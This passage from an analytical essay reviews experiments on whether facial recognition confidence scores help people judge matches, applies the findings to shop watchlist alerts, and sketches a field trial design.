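A move from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") counts as 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 6. Among people who saw scores, the average change for a pair correlated with its score, at 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for different-person pairs. Among people who did not see scores, both correlations were close to zero.

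Mueller and colleagues call this second group relatively over-confident on borderline pairs and recommend scores partly for that reason. But their system was right about every pair, including the borderline ones, so the people who followed it confidently on those pairs were right to. Anyone who copied all of its answers would have scored 100%, but nobody did. The experiment shows that people can read a score and adjust to it, but not whether this helps them catch a wrong match, because the system made none.

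A pilot study by Ng used a much weaker system. Thirty-two students judged 40 difficult pairs. Some students saw a dissimilarity score but no verdict, and the others had no help. Students who saw the score were right on 59.7% of different-person pairs and 64.7% of same-person pairs, compared with 68.4% and 67.5% for students without help. The published averages imply a d′ of about 0.93 for the students without help and about 0.91 for the software. In theory, the two together could have reached about 1.3, but the students who saw the score reached only about 0.62.

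Ng reports the fall in d′ as statistically significant, but the test has 62 degrees of freedom, and with 32 people it should have 30. The analysis may have counted each student twice, in which case the fall could easily be due to chance. The students had only brief instructions, and Ng did not check whether they understood that a higher number meant less similarity. Still, the pilot gives no reason to expect a poor system's scores to help untrained staff.

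### Why the two displays may work differently

Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score beside a verdict makes people more confident in the verdict, whereas a score alone makes them evaluate the evidence. This would explain why certainty rose in all cases in their own experiment but rose and fell with the score in the one by Mueller and colleagues. A worker who reads "match, 66%" might take the number as a reason to believe the verdict. If she reads only "66, threshold 60", she has to interpret the score herself.

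The idea is plausible but untested, because neither team compared the two displays. Their experiments also differed in other ways. Mueller and colleagues told people how accurate the system was. They also had them judge each pair before seeing the score, which may have encouraged them to evaluate the score. Kokje and colleagues showed volunteers the advice immediately and told them nothing about its accuracy. Also, anyone who knows the threshold can work out the verdict from the score, even if the display leaves the verdict out.

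The suggestion is also hard to apply to a watchlist, because the worker can infer the verdict from the alert itself. Even if a shop removed the word "match" and displayed only the score, her position would still be closer to that of the volunteers who saw both the score and the verdict. The more encouraging results for scores may therefore apply least to her.

### Scores assigned at random

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 volunteers compared a surveillance image of a robbery suspect with three faces that a computer had supposedly found. The researchers had picked the faces from the internet because they resembled the suspect, and presumably none of the three men was guilty. The faces appeared in random order with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

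| Score shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of the 110 people who chose a face |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

Participants rated men with higher scores as more similar to the robber, but were not more likely to choose them as the robber. Somebody could rate the man with a score of 98 as the most similar and still choose another man. If shop staff behaved the same way, a misleadingly high score would change their impression of a customer without leading them to accuse him.

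It would be unwise to rely on the difference in ratings, because the order of the faces may explain some of it. The first face on the page always had the score of 98 and the last always had 84. One journal reviewer, whose comments were published with Stewart and Kukucka's paper, pointed out that each person made only one such decision and so could not learn how far to trust the scores. Another reviewer thought the faces were not very alike, which may have weakened the effect. Only 21 of the 149 volunteers made fewer than two errors in a six-item attention check, and the researchers kept everyone in the analysis.

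The more worrying result is that 110 people, three-quarters of those who answered, chose an innocent man. All three scores were high, and nobody saw the faces without scores, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the scores encouraged people to choose somebody. For a shop, that possibility matters more than how people choose between candidates, because an alert shows only one face and the worker has to decide whether to act on it.

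### Following the score against one's own eyes

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines an AI's "metacognitive sensitivity" as how well its confidence separates its right decisions from its wrong ones. This quality makes a confidence score useful. For a face recognition system, the distance between a score and the threshold can serve as the confidence. If the separation were perfect, every mistake would be closer to the threshold than any correct answer.

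The face experiments differed greatly in how well their scores distinguished the algorithm's mistakes from its correct answers. Carragher and Hancock's scores separated the two perfectly, while those in Ng's main experiment supported the wrong labels. The random scores of 98, 90 and 84 contained no information. Kokje and colleagues used a real algorithm whose mistakes mostly fell near the threshold, as most of Corsight's false alerts did in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

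Surprisingly, scores did not measurably help people catch mistakes in the experiment by Kokje and colleagues. One reason may be that the same pairs tend to be hard for both people and algorithms. When Carragher and Hancock compared an algorithm's scores with how often unaided volunteers judged each pair correctly, the correlation was 0.56 for same-person pairs and a weaker −0.27 for different-person pairs. A low score gives a worker reason to rely more on her own judgment, but often on the pairs she is most likely to misjudge.

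A second reason is that a score is most useful to someone who will follow it when it contradicts what she sees. Suppose that, on the busier day in the earlier invented example, the worker accepts 67% of correct alerts and 21% of false ones, about the same as the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the score. The table gives the chance that an alert is correct.

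| What her screen shows | Before she compares the faces | If they look the same to her | If they look different to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 69% | 88% | 48% |
| A score just above the threshold | 22% | 47% | 10% |
| A higher score | 91% | 97% | 81% |

If a shop considers a wrongful approach four times as bad as a missed offender, its staff should act only when a match is more than 80% likely to be correct. Without a score, a worker should approach the customers who look like their photographs. If she can see the score, she should act on every alert above 80% and no others, even when she would judge the match differently by eye.

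Over 100 such days, she approaches 302 people on the watchlist and 42 innocent customers under the first rule, and 405 and 40 under the second. The potential gain is large, but to achieve it she has to approach customers who don't look like the person in the photograph and ignore others who do.

People do not seem willing to work like this. Carragher and Hancock's volunteers could see the scores and knew that the system was nearly always right, yet each still rejected at least nine correct answers. Their reluctance may be sensible outside the laboratory. On the quieter day in the same example, a higher-scoring alert is right only 46% of the time if the faces look different to the worker, so she should go back to trusting her eyes even though the score is the same.

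### Pilots, call screeners and other AI advice

Displaying scores has worked better in some other jobs. Ng cites a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots had an automated aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Pilots who received continual updates on the aid's confidence judged its reliability and handled the simulated icing better than those who knew only its overall accuracy.

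In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested an AI's confidence scores with people predicting whether someone's income was above a certain level. The scores helped people trust the AI when it was likely to be right and doubt it when it wasn't, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so that they can improve on its answer when it is unsure.

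The pilots had such knowledge because they could feel how the aircraft responded. So did the staff in a 2020 study of child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. These workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether to send an investigator. A technical fault had caused the software to display some scores wrongly. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some of these decisions needed a supervisor's approval.

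This is unusually good evidence because it concerns experienced staff making real decisions with a score in front of them. It shows that staff can see a score without letting it overwhelm their judgement. But they could check the score against the caller's account and the family's records, while a shop worker has two photographs that the system has already compared. Her equivalent of those other sources would be whatever she notices about the customer in person.

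Recent work suggests that an AI's certainty makes the people it advises more confident. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their ratings averaged about 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.63 when it was low. The difference between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong was smaller, at about 0.14, so people's confidence depended more on how certain the AI was than on whether it was right. But the cases on which the AI was certain may have been easier, which would have given people good reason to feel more confident.

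People may respond differently when a system accuses someone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the finding in its title. If that reluctance extends to watchlists, where every alert amounts to an accusation, staff who see a high score might let a listed person go rather than follow the system too readily. Both reactions could occur in the same shop, with a high score making one guard bolder while another still refuses to confront anyone based on an automated alert.

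### What a trial with real alerts would need

None of the face experiments took place in a shop or a police van. Mueller and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no comparable data from police officers or Border Force staff, and thought that people who knew the consequences of a mistake might be less biased.

A trial among frontline staff could show the score with a random half of alerts and hide it for the rest. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of the face experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Mueller and colleagues. The trial would also need far more mistakes by the system than those experiments had, since Carragher and Hancock's volunteers saw two each and Mueller and colleagues' saw none. *Beyond Predictions* (2025), an experiment on a different kind of prediction, comes closer to what is needed. Its participants each made 40 predictions with an AI that was right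 80% of the time, so each saw about eight wrong answers, and they earned a bonus that depended on the results.

Suppose staff who see no score accept 47% of false alerts. That was the rate in the London police deployments if every match the officers rejected was false. To reliably detect a fall to 37%, the trial would need about 380 false alerts with scores and 380 without. Facewatch sends about 1,650 alerts a day. Its shops would produce enough false alerts in three days if one in six alerts is wrong, but would need more than six years if 99.98% are right.

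In either case, a specialist would have to judge the images afterwards without seeing the score or the worker's decision, and would still misjudge some close look-alikes. The trial would also have to count the listed people whom staff let go. Otherwise, a score that merely made staff more cautious would look like an improvement.
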